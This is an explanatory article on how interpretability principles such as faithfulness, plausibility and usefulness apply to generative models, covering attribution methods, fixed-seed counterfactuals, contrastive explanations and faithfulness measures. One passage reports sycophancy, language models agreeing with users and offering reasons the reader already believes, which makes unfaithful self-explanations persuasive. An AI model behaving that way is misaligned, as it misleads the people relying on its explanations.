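# Interpretability principles and how they are used to explain deep generative models

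## What generative models do and what can be explained about them

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a trained machine-learning model does. It produces explanations, which are statements, scores or pictures meant to show how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers judge explanations by a few principles. An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually does. Where possible, the model should be transparent, meaning that a person can follow its workings directly. The explanation should also be useful to the person who receives it. Researchers developed these principles mostly by working with classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph or a loan application and return one label.

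A generative model returns new data, such as a paragraph, a picture or a few seconds of video. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over high-dimensional data, so that it can produce new examples resembling the old ones. The true distribution of, say, all photographs is unknown, so developers take a finite collection of examples and adjust the network's parameters $\phi$ until the model's own distribution $p_\phi$ comes close to the one behind the collection. A standard way to do this is to maximise the average log-probability that the model assigns to the training examples. Each output is then a sample $x \sim p_\phi$, so a second draw will usually give something different.

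The samples are large. In *Generative Models*, Lu (2026) represents an image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A 512 × 512 image therefore contains 786,432 numbers, and a video at the same resolution contains that many per frame.

### Four families of generative model

A neural network can easily give every possible picture a score. Turning the scores into probabilities is harder, because probabilities have to add up to one and no computer can sum over all possible pictures. Lai and colleagues present the main families of generative model as different ways to avoid computing this sum. A model's family also determines which numbers are available for explaining its outputs.

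Autoregressive models cut the data into a sequence and produce it one piece at a time. Most large language models are of this kind. Their pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is a distribution over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which is small enough to sum over. The network computes one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. A sampler then draws a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. *Heads or Tails* (2025) separates the network, which supplies a next-token distribution, from the sampling function, which takes that distribution and a random number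 between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Once the random number is known, the whole step is deterministic.

Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE builds its output from a latent variable $z$, an unobserved random quantity that usually follows a plain Gaussian distribution. A network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over data, $p_\phi(x\mid z)$, and a sample from that distribution is the output. During training another network, the encoder, works in the opposite direction and estimates which values of $z$ could have given rise to a training example. The exact probability of an example would need an integral over every possible $z$, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

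$$\log p_\phi(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(z\mid x)}\left[\log p_\phi(x\mid z)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The expectation is high when the decoder reconstructs the example well. The other term is a distance between distributions that keeps the encoder's estimates close to the Gaussian.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, also begins with random noise $z$. A generator network $G$ turns the noise into a picture in a single pass. Training pairs it with a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a picture is real, and pushes the two networks in opposite directions on one objective:

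$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

A GAN does not compute a probability for its outputs, so someone explaining a portrait it generated cannot use the portrait's log-probability and must measure something else about the image, such as the score a separate smile detector gives it.

Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in steps. For training, developers corrupt real pictures little by little. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of explanation methods for generative AI, gives the corrupting step as

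$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\;\beta_t I\right)$$

In a diffusion model, each forward step scales down the picture's pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$, until almost only noise remains. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate a picture, a program draws a full array of noise $x_T$ and applies the learned step repeatedly until it reaches a clean picture $x_0$. In the standard recipe, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the sampler also adds fresh Gaussian noise at every denoising step except the last, as *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains. Text-to-image systems also feed an encoding of the prompt into the process, which steers the picture towards the description. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), diffusion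 models have overtaken GANs on many benchmarks, especially in covering the full variety of the data and in training reliably. Lu says they underlie today's leading image and video systems.

### The vocabulary of explanation

When any of these networks runs, each layer computes a vector of numbers for the given input, called the layer's activation. In a GAN, the noise $z$ is a latent variable, and the vectors that the generator's layers compute from $z$ are activations. A software random number generator produces the random draws, and a number called the seed determines them, so the same model with the same prompt and seed gives the same output.

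Researchers find out what a model's output depends on by changing something and running the model again. An ablation removes or replaces one part of the input, the training data or the model, such as a word in the prompt, a photograph in the training set or a neuron. An intervention manually sets an internal value, such as an activation, and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. The results are often expressed as an attribution, a set of scores that divides responsibility for an output among its possible causes.

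Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed methods for attributing a model's output to its inputs, training examples and internal components, but that these methods rely on the same few techniques. Researchers perturb one of these factors and measure the effect, compute a gradient (the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in the factor), or fit a simple linear model to the results of many perturbations. The amount of computation differs enormously, though. Removing a word from a prompt takes one more run of the model, whereas removing a training example strictly requires training the model again without it.

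Explanations also differ in scale. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of a model that classes a hotel review as negative, where a local explanation identifies the phrases that most influenced the result. The paper also distinguishes interpretable models from explainability techniques. An interpretable model, such as a linear formula with few terms, is designed to be easy to describe accurately. An explainability technique helps people reason about a model that lacks this property by producing a post hoc explanation, which is one made after training. Explanations of large generative models are nearly always post hoc.

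### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over unchanged

With a classifier, the thing to explain is the label it predicts, such as "dog" with a probability of 0.93. In an early method that Zhang and colleagues describe, a researcher covers parts of the photograph with grey squares and watches that probability fall. A generated image has no such probability to track. Schneider points out that a yes-or-no classifier's output is one bit, while a generated image can contain millions, so no user could take in the reasons for every detail. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, also judge existing interpretability methods frequently ill-suited to deep generative models, partly because the outputs are so complex and high-dimensional. Counting bits is a crude way to measure how much needs explaining, since most of the bits in a picture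 interest nobody. Someone still has to decide which aspects of the picture matter, a decision that a classifier's designers make when they choose the labels.

Randomness also makes generative models harder to explain. Classifiers are often explained with counterfactuals, which identify a minimal change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if it had been 16,000 dollars smaller. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives four reasons why this method does not transfer directly to language models. First, a text has no single dimension along which a decision could flip. Second, the prompt is ordered language, whereas most existing methods expect a set of features. Third, part of a prompt can be removed in many ways, such as deleting, masking or paraphrasing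 it, and the result depends on which one the researcher picks. Fourth, the same prompt can produce a different output on the next run, so searching for an input change that alters the output becomes trivial when the output may change anyway.

### Choosing what to explain

Attribution starts with choosing the explained quantity, the number whose change the explanation will account for. For a language model, this involves several decisions, beginning with whether to explain one token or the whole response.

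Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the word scalarizer for a function that turns a response into a number. When the model's probabilities are available, they hold the original response $y$ fixed, alter the prompt $x$, and compute the average log-probability of the response's $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x;y)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

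For a one-token response, this is the same as the classifier's case, with the token as the label. For longer responses, the average can hide a change that matters to the reader. Suppose that removing a name from the prompt lowers the log-probability of one token in a hundred-token summary by 3, a twentyfold drop in probability, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The average falls by only 0.03. Each term is also conditioned on the earlier tokens of the original response, so once the response has mentioned Paris, later mentions of Paris may stay probable however the prompt is changed. Explaining each token separately avoids the averaging but leaves the reader with a hundred sets of scores, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues count as a drawback of an existing tool that works this way.

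Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. The scalarizer must then compare the response to the changed prompt with the original response, for example by measuring their similarity in meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these text-only measures give attributions close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. When a model samples its responses, however, the two differ partly because the prompt changed and partly by chance.

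One remedy is to explain the distribution of outputs rather than a single output. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and scored the sentiment of each story with a classifier. Most of the stories were negative, but not all. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero. The word therefore explains why the average was negative, but not why any particular story was. Many stories were still negative without it, so a user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have needed another explanation, and might not have found one. Goethals and colleagues apply the same reasoning to toxic text. If 3 or 4 percent of responses are toxic, the explanation should account for that share rather than the average score.

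The number of runs matters as well. Goethals and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt in most of their case studies, and a hundred for toxicity. With ten runs, a share near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a word can seem to push the model across a threshold by chance.

#### Holding the random draws fixed

A user may want to know how a particular response would have changed if the model had sampled a different word. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and sampling the rest afresh might produce a polite thank-you, but that ending reflects new random draws as well as the new word. With the original draws held fixed, the response in the paper's illustration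 continues by saying that purple is the colour of lavender, following the same pattern as the original.

Reusing the seed is not enough to achieve this. The edited text goes back into the model as a longer input, generation resumes at a later position, and the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at every position and replay it. Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise $u_v$ from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of every token $v$ in the vocabulary and takes the largest total:

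$$x_t=\arg\max_{v}\left\{\log p(v\mid x_{<t})+u_v\right\}$$

As *Gumbel Machine* (2026) explains, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but it records the random noise separately so that a program can reuse it. If the noise wasn't recorded, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) draws noise values consistent with the text the model generated.

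The answer still depends on the sampler. For example, a sampler might lay tokens A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, end to end between 0 and 1 and return the token whose interval contains a random number. If that number is 0.35, the sampler returns B. If an edit then changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.60 and 0.04, the same number returns A, even though B's probability grew by a larger factor than A's. A Gumbel-max sampler that had drawn B would still return B, because it never switches to a token whose probability grew by a smaller factor. Both samplers produce identical statistics over many runs, so no amount of output could reveal which counterfactual is correct. The system's code would settle the question, but without it a fixed-seed explanation depends on an assumption about how the system draws its tokens.

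In image models, fixing the seed makes the effect of a prompt change easier to see. Two images generated from the same noise, with one word of the prompt changed, tend to share much of their layout, so the differences are easier to notice. One seed is only one case, so a general claim about the word requires repeating the comparison over many seeds.

### Why this rather than that?

Even a single token can be too much to explain at once, because the choice of a next word settles grammar, number, tense and meaning together. An attribution for the word's probability mixes the evidence for all of them. People usually explain things more narrowly. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), drawing on work in philosophy and cognitive science, describes human explanations as contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened instead of another particular thing.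 In its example, a reading question asks how Ann will travel, and a mention of the train station explains why the answer is "by train" and not "on foot".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this idea to language models. They call the word the model predicted the target and the alternative the foil. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient methods tend to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, in this case "from", which accounts for the ending "-ing" and little else. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. One of their scores uses ablation. Writing $q$ for the model's output value for a token, $y_t$ for the target, $y_f$ for the foil and $x_{\neg i}$ for the prompt without its $i$-th token, they define

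$$S(x_i)=\left[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_t\mid x_{\neg i})\right]-\left[q(y_f\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x_{\neg i})\right]$$

If $q$ is a log-probability, $S$ is the change in the log-odds of target over foil, $\log(p_t/p_f)$. The softmax denominator cancels in the log-odds, leaving the difference between the target and foil logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) computes how much each input token contributed to that difference.

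Yin and Neubig also tested whether the contrast helps people. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had more likely predicted, and they were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation. Ordinary ablation scores raised this to 63.1 percent, and contrastive ones to 64.6 percent. Participants called the contrastive scores useful in 65 percent of cases and the ordinary scores useful in 47 percent. So the contrast improved people's opinion of the explanations far more than it improved their guesses. The study was also small and used a model that is now very old. The better argument for contrastive explanation is probably that the foil changes what there is to explain.

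Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at probability 0.8 and "Lyon" at 0.05. An ablation that removes the word "capital" lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.4 and raises that of "Lyon" to 0.2.

| Explained quantity | With "capital" | Without "capital" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Log-probability of Paris | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
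| Log-odds of Paris over Lyon | 2.77 | 0.69 | −2.08 |

Removing the word "capital" lowers the log-probability of Paris by 0.69 and the log-odds of Paris over Lyon by 2.08, three times as much. The extra 1.39 comes from Lyon, whose probability quadruples when the word is removed. That makes sense, because "capital" is what separates Paris from other French cities. If the foil had been a word whose probability halved, as that of Paris did, the log-odds would not have changed and "capital" would have scored zero. These results don't contradict each other, but they show that a word's importance depends on the quantity measured, so a report of that importance is incomplete unless it names the quantity.

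In this example too, the effect of the word "capital" depends on the seed. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "Paris" whenever the number is below the probability of "Paris". A draw of 0.3 gives "Paris" with or without the word "capital", so the word made no difference in that run. A draw of 0.6 gives "Paris" only with the word. Over many runs, half of the "Paris" responses would have been different without the word.

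### Four places to look, and what users need

Once researchers have chosen what to explain, they can look for its causes in four places. The prompt is the easiest to experiment on, since anyone with access to the model can edit it. The training data can help explain how the model came to behave as it does. Researchers can also study the computation between input and output, including activations, neurons and larger components. Finally, a language model can explain itself, either on request or in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes its answer. The framework of Zhang and colleagues covers the prompt, the data and the internal components. Schneider lists the model, its optimisation, the training data and the prompt as sources, and treats self-explanation separately, warning that such accounts are not necessarily faithful. In practice, the choice often depends on access,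 because companies that sell the most widely used models seldom let outsiders see the internals or the training data. Outsiders can then study only the prompt and what the model writes about itself.

Schneider also considers what users of generative AI need from explanations more than users of classifiers did. He keeps the older requirements, such as faithfulness, but doubts that an explanation can still be complete when outputs, data and models are this large. Two of the requirements he adds follow from that doubt. Interactivity means that users can ask about the aspect they care about, such as the tone of a letter, and then ask follow-up questions. Dynamic explanations select the aspects automatically, so the explanation of one picture might cover its mood, while that of another might cover an object in it.

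Verifiability, another addition, means that an explanation should help readers check whether the output is correct. It addresses hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods. Verifiability differs from faithfulness, since a cited source may let a reader confirm an answer even if the source played no part in producing it. Schneider makes a similar point about chains of thought, which he thinks may be useful for checking an answer even when they are unreliable accounts of the model's inner workings. An explanation should also convey how uncertain the output is, since readers can infer very little from a confident tone.

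The remaining requirements concern the people and companies around the model. Lineage is a record of who supplied the data and the model, and which of them contributed to a result. Copyright disputes have made this record urgent. Schneider wants explanations to meet the same standards of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers set for outputs. He also includes security and cost, which both conflict with openness. He describes a study of price negotiations in which people asked a language model what criteria it used for its decisions, then exploited the answer to get better deals. Explanations can also give away commercial value, because a competitor can train another model on a model's written reasoning.

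## What makes an explanation faithful to a model

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model actually does. People easily confuse this with plausibility, which is how convincing they find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show why the difference matters using the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge weighs the prediction using reasons that played no part in it, and cannot detect the error from the prediction or the explanation.

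Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one.

### Useful, true and complete explanations

An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with them, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a separate dimension from faithfulness and plausibility.

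An explanation can be faithful even when the model's output is false. If a user pastes an outdated article into a prompt and the model repeats the article's mistake, an explanation that points to the article is still faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Plausible to Actionable* about language models that explain themselves. Such a model may get the answer wrong and still correctly describe how it got there. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring faithfulness against reasons that people have marked as correct. Those reasons reflect how a person would solve the task, and a model that solves it badly needs a different explanation.

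A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. "The first line of the prompt was one reason for the French answer" may be accurate but leave out a great deal. Some loss is unavoidable because an explanation simplifies the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful methods are for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, rather than refute one method after another by counterexample. But an omission is misleading when readers assume that nothing else mattered.

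### Why fluent text makes the confusion worse

A bad heat map often has visible flaws, such as bright patches on commas or in an empty corner of a photograph, but a language model's explanation of its own answer nearly always reads well because developers train these models to write coherent and helpful prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users and so to offer reasons the reader already believes. They cite experiments in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. The reader's expertise also matters, since technical vocabulary that convinces a patient may seem like nonsense to a doctor. Fluency is therefore not evidence that a model's explanation of itself, or its chain of thought, is either faithful or unfaithful.

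Experiments also show that the explanation that agrees better with human judgment can be less faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and compared several ways of scoring words by importance. These included attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each token, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many perturbations. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human marks (0.42 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by an average of 0.19 against 0.13 for attention.

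*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared explanations' overlap with human marks to a measure of faithfulness for three language models and found correlations within 0.04 of zero. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that even the human marks themselves do not necessarily score well on the standard measures of faithfulness.

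### Three measures

Most of those measures rest on a simple idea. If an explanation identifies what mattered, then changing those parts of the input should change the output, and changing the rest should not. Let $s(x)$ be the explained quantity for the input $x$, such as the probability of a response, and let $R$ be a rationale, meaning a set of words that someone offers as the reason for the output. DeYoung and colleagues define

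$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the rationale and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without it. Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when the rationale stands alone, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the rationale is gone, so a high value is good. Readers have to watch the signs, because some papers reverse them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), for instance, looks for high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

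An attribution gives every word a number, which allows a stricter test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score will respond to a change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\left[s(x)-s(x-I)\right]\right)^{2}\right]$$

To measure infidelity, the researcher draws a perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual drop in the model's output with $I^{\top}\phi$, the drop predicted from the attribution $\phi$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops. When the perturbation deletes words, the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted words' scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, sufficiency and a related deletion test to six language models, holding the response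 fixed.

### Two instructions to answer in French

Suppose a prompt tells the model twice, in different words, to answer in French. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, the probability of a French answer is 0.9 with either or both instructions and 0.1 with neither. Someone explains the French answer by citing the first instruction.

| Rationale | Probability if only it remains | Sufficiency (low is good) | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
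|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second instruction | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The explanation is perfect on sufficiency, because the first instruction alone gives the full 0.9, but it fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting that instruction changes nothing. Naming both instructions does well on both measures. However, researchers limit the length of a rationale, because one that includes the entire prompt always has a sufficiency of zero, which counts as perfect. If the limit leaves room for only one instruction, no choice satisfies both measures.

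The reverse can also happen. Suppose one line of the prompt reads "Answer in the language of the country named below" and another reads "France", and the probability of French is 0.9 with both lines and 0.1 otherwise. The first line has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the best possible in this example, because removing it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Its sufficiency is also 0.8, but this is the worst possible score, because keeping only that line lowers the probability by the same amount.

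Infidelity gives yet another result for the original prompt. Suppose the researcher deletes the first instruction, the second or both, equally often. An attribution that gives the first instruction 0.8 and the second zero predicts a drop of 0.8 when only the first is deleted, but no drop occurs. Its infidelity is 0.64/3, or about 0.21. An attribution of zero for both instructions has the same infidelity, because it misses the real drop when both are deleted. Splitting the credit, 0.4 each, lowers infidelity to 0.11, and the best possible scores, about 0.27 each, lower it to 0.07. No pair of scores brings it to zero, because adding separate contributions cannot represent a case where either instruction is enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of contributions among the implicit assumptions behind tests of this sort.

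The result also depends on the choice of deletions. If the researcher deletes only one instruction at a time, the all-zero attribution becomes perfect. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations, so the researcher's choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. For vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. For removals of single features, it is the drop in output that each removal causes. For removals of whole groups, weighted in a particular way, it is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. In this example, the Shapley value gives 0.4 to each instruction.

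### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts can arise even in quite orderly models, not only in contrived prompts with redundant instructions. They construct a score over four features that never falls when a feature is added, and three attributions of the same output. The first attribution has an infidelity of 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the other two. The second has the best sufficiency, 13 against 19 and 14, and the third has the best comprehensiveness, 19 against 14 and 15. Each measure therefore ranks a different explanation first, and for every pair of measures there are two explanations that they rank in opposite orders.

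To locate the source of the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega;s)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ determines the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which to run the model. The assessment $\ell$ specifies what response to each comparison counts in favour of the explanation $e$, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Sufficiency uses a single comparison, the prompt reduced to the rationale, and a high score counts in favour. Comprehensiveness also uses one, the prompt without the rationale, but there a low score counts in favour. Neither measure has anything to aggregate. Infidelity uses many comparisons, assesses each by the squared error of the attribution's prediction and takes the mean. Shanklin and colleagues recast eight published measures in this way.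 Some test whether the attribution predicts changes in the score, some whether the output depends on the named features, and some whether those features are enough to support the output.

They interpret the differences as gaps in the requirement. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but an explanation can only be accurate if it makes a definite claim, and "the first instruction" does not. A reader may take it to mean that the instruction was enough to produce French, which is true, or that the answer would have changed without it, which is false. The explanation's purpose has to determine which meaning is intended, because neither its wording nor the requirement of accuracy does.

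Shanklin and colleagues reject two other readings. The first is that people disagree fundamentally about what faithfulness means, as they do about fairness or privacy. One camp might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires only that removing the named features lower the score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the eight measures share a standard, since each checks a claim against the scores the model returns. The second reading is that the measures are imperfect instruments for one quantity. But the recast versions reproduce the originals exactly, so the measures define different quantities. Better measurement would not make them agree, and in the French case both zeros are exact.

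The reply about thermometers is convincing, but the reply about contested concepts is weaker because the framework admits only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This rules out measures that inspect the internal computation, so their absence from the comparison is not evidence that everyone shares one standard. Shanklin and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales for prediction models. It does not cover written explanations or circuits, the small parts of a network that some researchers offer as explanations of the whole. For generative models, researchers must also decide which quantity to explain, which adds a fourth open decision to their three.

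#### Letting the purpose decide

A case study by Shanklin and colleagues shows how far an explanation's purpose can determine what counts as faithful. US lenders must state the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, computed on the log-odds of default. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. But fixing either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

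Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would correct this notice but fail in other cases. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, just as with deleting one French instruction. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to account for joint effects. They do give good reasons for comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval threshold rather than with an ideal customer, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

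### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model and keeps the input the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier's output. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, then destroying that learning should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of saliency maps. In the first, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until the whole network was random. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time. After each step, they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "coat", and trained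 a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which computes its map from one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative values as it traces the gradient backwards, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the object in the picture, and they would have done so for any network.

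Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, two popular methods, both involve multiplying a gradient by the pixel values, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately, a change that someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

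A map that fails the test is no use for debugging a model, because it ignores the weights and so cannot reveal a fault in them. But passing proves little, since any method whose output varies with the weights will pass, including one that turns them into meaningless patterns. Researchers have since also run random-network tests on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features.

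### Ablated inputs that resemble nothing in training

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and most forms of infidelity depend on how the model behaves when part of its input is missing. But a photograph with a grey square in the middle or a sentence reduced to two adjectives may be unlike anything in the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues pointed out that when a model does worse on such an input, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

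Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs strengthening. For one fixed model, removing the words certainly caused the drop in output. But readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a developer trains BERT, an early language model from Google, to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher then explains a classification by replacing the word with a special mask token. The mask never occurred in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Every importance score compares the output for the real word with this largely accidental output.

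Their remedy is to include ablated inputs in training. They added to each batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This made the models much more robust to ablation but lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. The method requires control of the training, which hardly anyone who studies a commercial language model has. The resulting explanations also describe the retrained model, which may not behave like the one in use.

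The choice of replacement matters even in the simplest models. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) studies the deletion test for images, which replaces pixels in order of supposed importance and rewards methods that make the score fall fast. A linear model multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, so methods that multiply gradient and input rank highest. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output in proportion to $w_i$, whatever the pixel's value, so the plain gradient ranks highest. The paper proves both results and shows that the ranking also changed with the replacement on a real image classifier, tested with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs.

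They also compared replacements by how much information each removed and how far the resulting images were from the network's training data. Among existing replacements, those that removed the most information produced the images furthest from that data. The reverse test, which restores important pixels to a blank image, gave more consistent rankings. But 80 percent of its score came from images that were still far from the training data, so the consistency is only weak evidence that the test is reliable.

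#### What changes with language models

Language models are trained on plenty of broken and abbreviated text, so a missing word may disrupt them less than a grey square disrupts an image classifier. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless doubt that ablation tests suit language models. Removing a comma or simply rerunning the same prompt can change an answer, so it is hard to attribute a change to the ablated words. Damaged text can also cause a model to refuse. A model may also use what it learned in training to fill the gap, and some still predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed.

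Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this last behaviour can count against an explanation that credited those words. It often does, but the French example suggests caution. Knowledge from training can act like the second instruction, so removing a passage from the prompt may make no difference even when that passage is enough to produce the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports this problem with generated biographies, where comprehensiveness was limited for every method because the models could write plausible text without the deleted sentences. Comparing texts by similarity also biased the test towards methods based on matching words, which did well simply because the texts shared vocabulary.

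### Testing the measures themselves

A comprehensiveness score of 0.7 means little without a score for random words to compare it with. DeYoung and colleagues reported random baselines from the start, and Basu and Chakraborty turn the comparison into a test. They keep the top fifth of the words in an explanation, ablate the others and record how much of the model's original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

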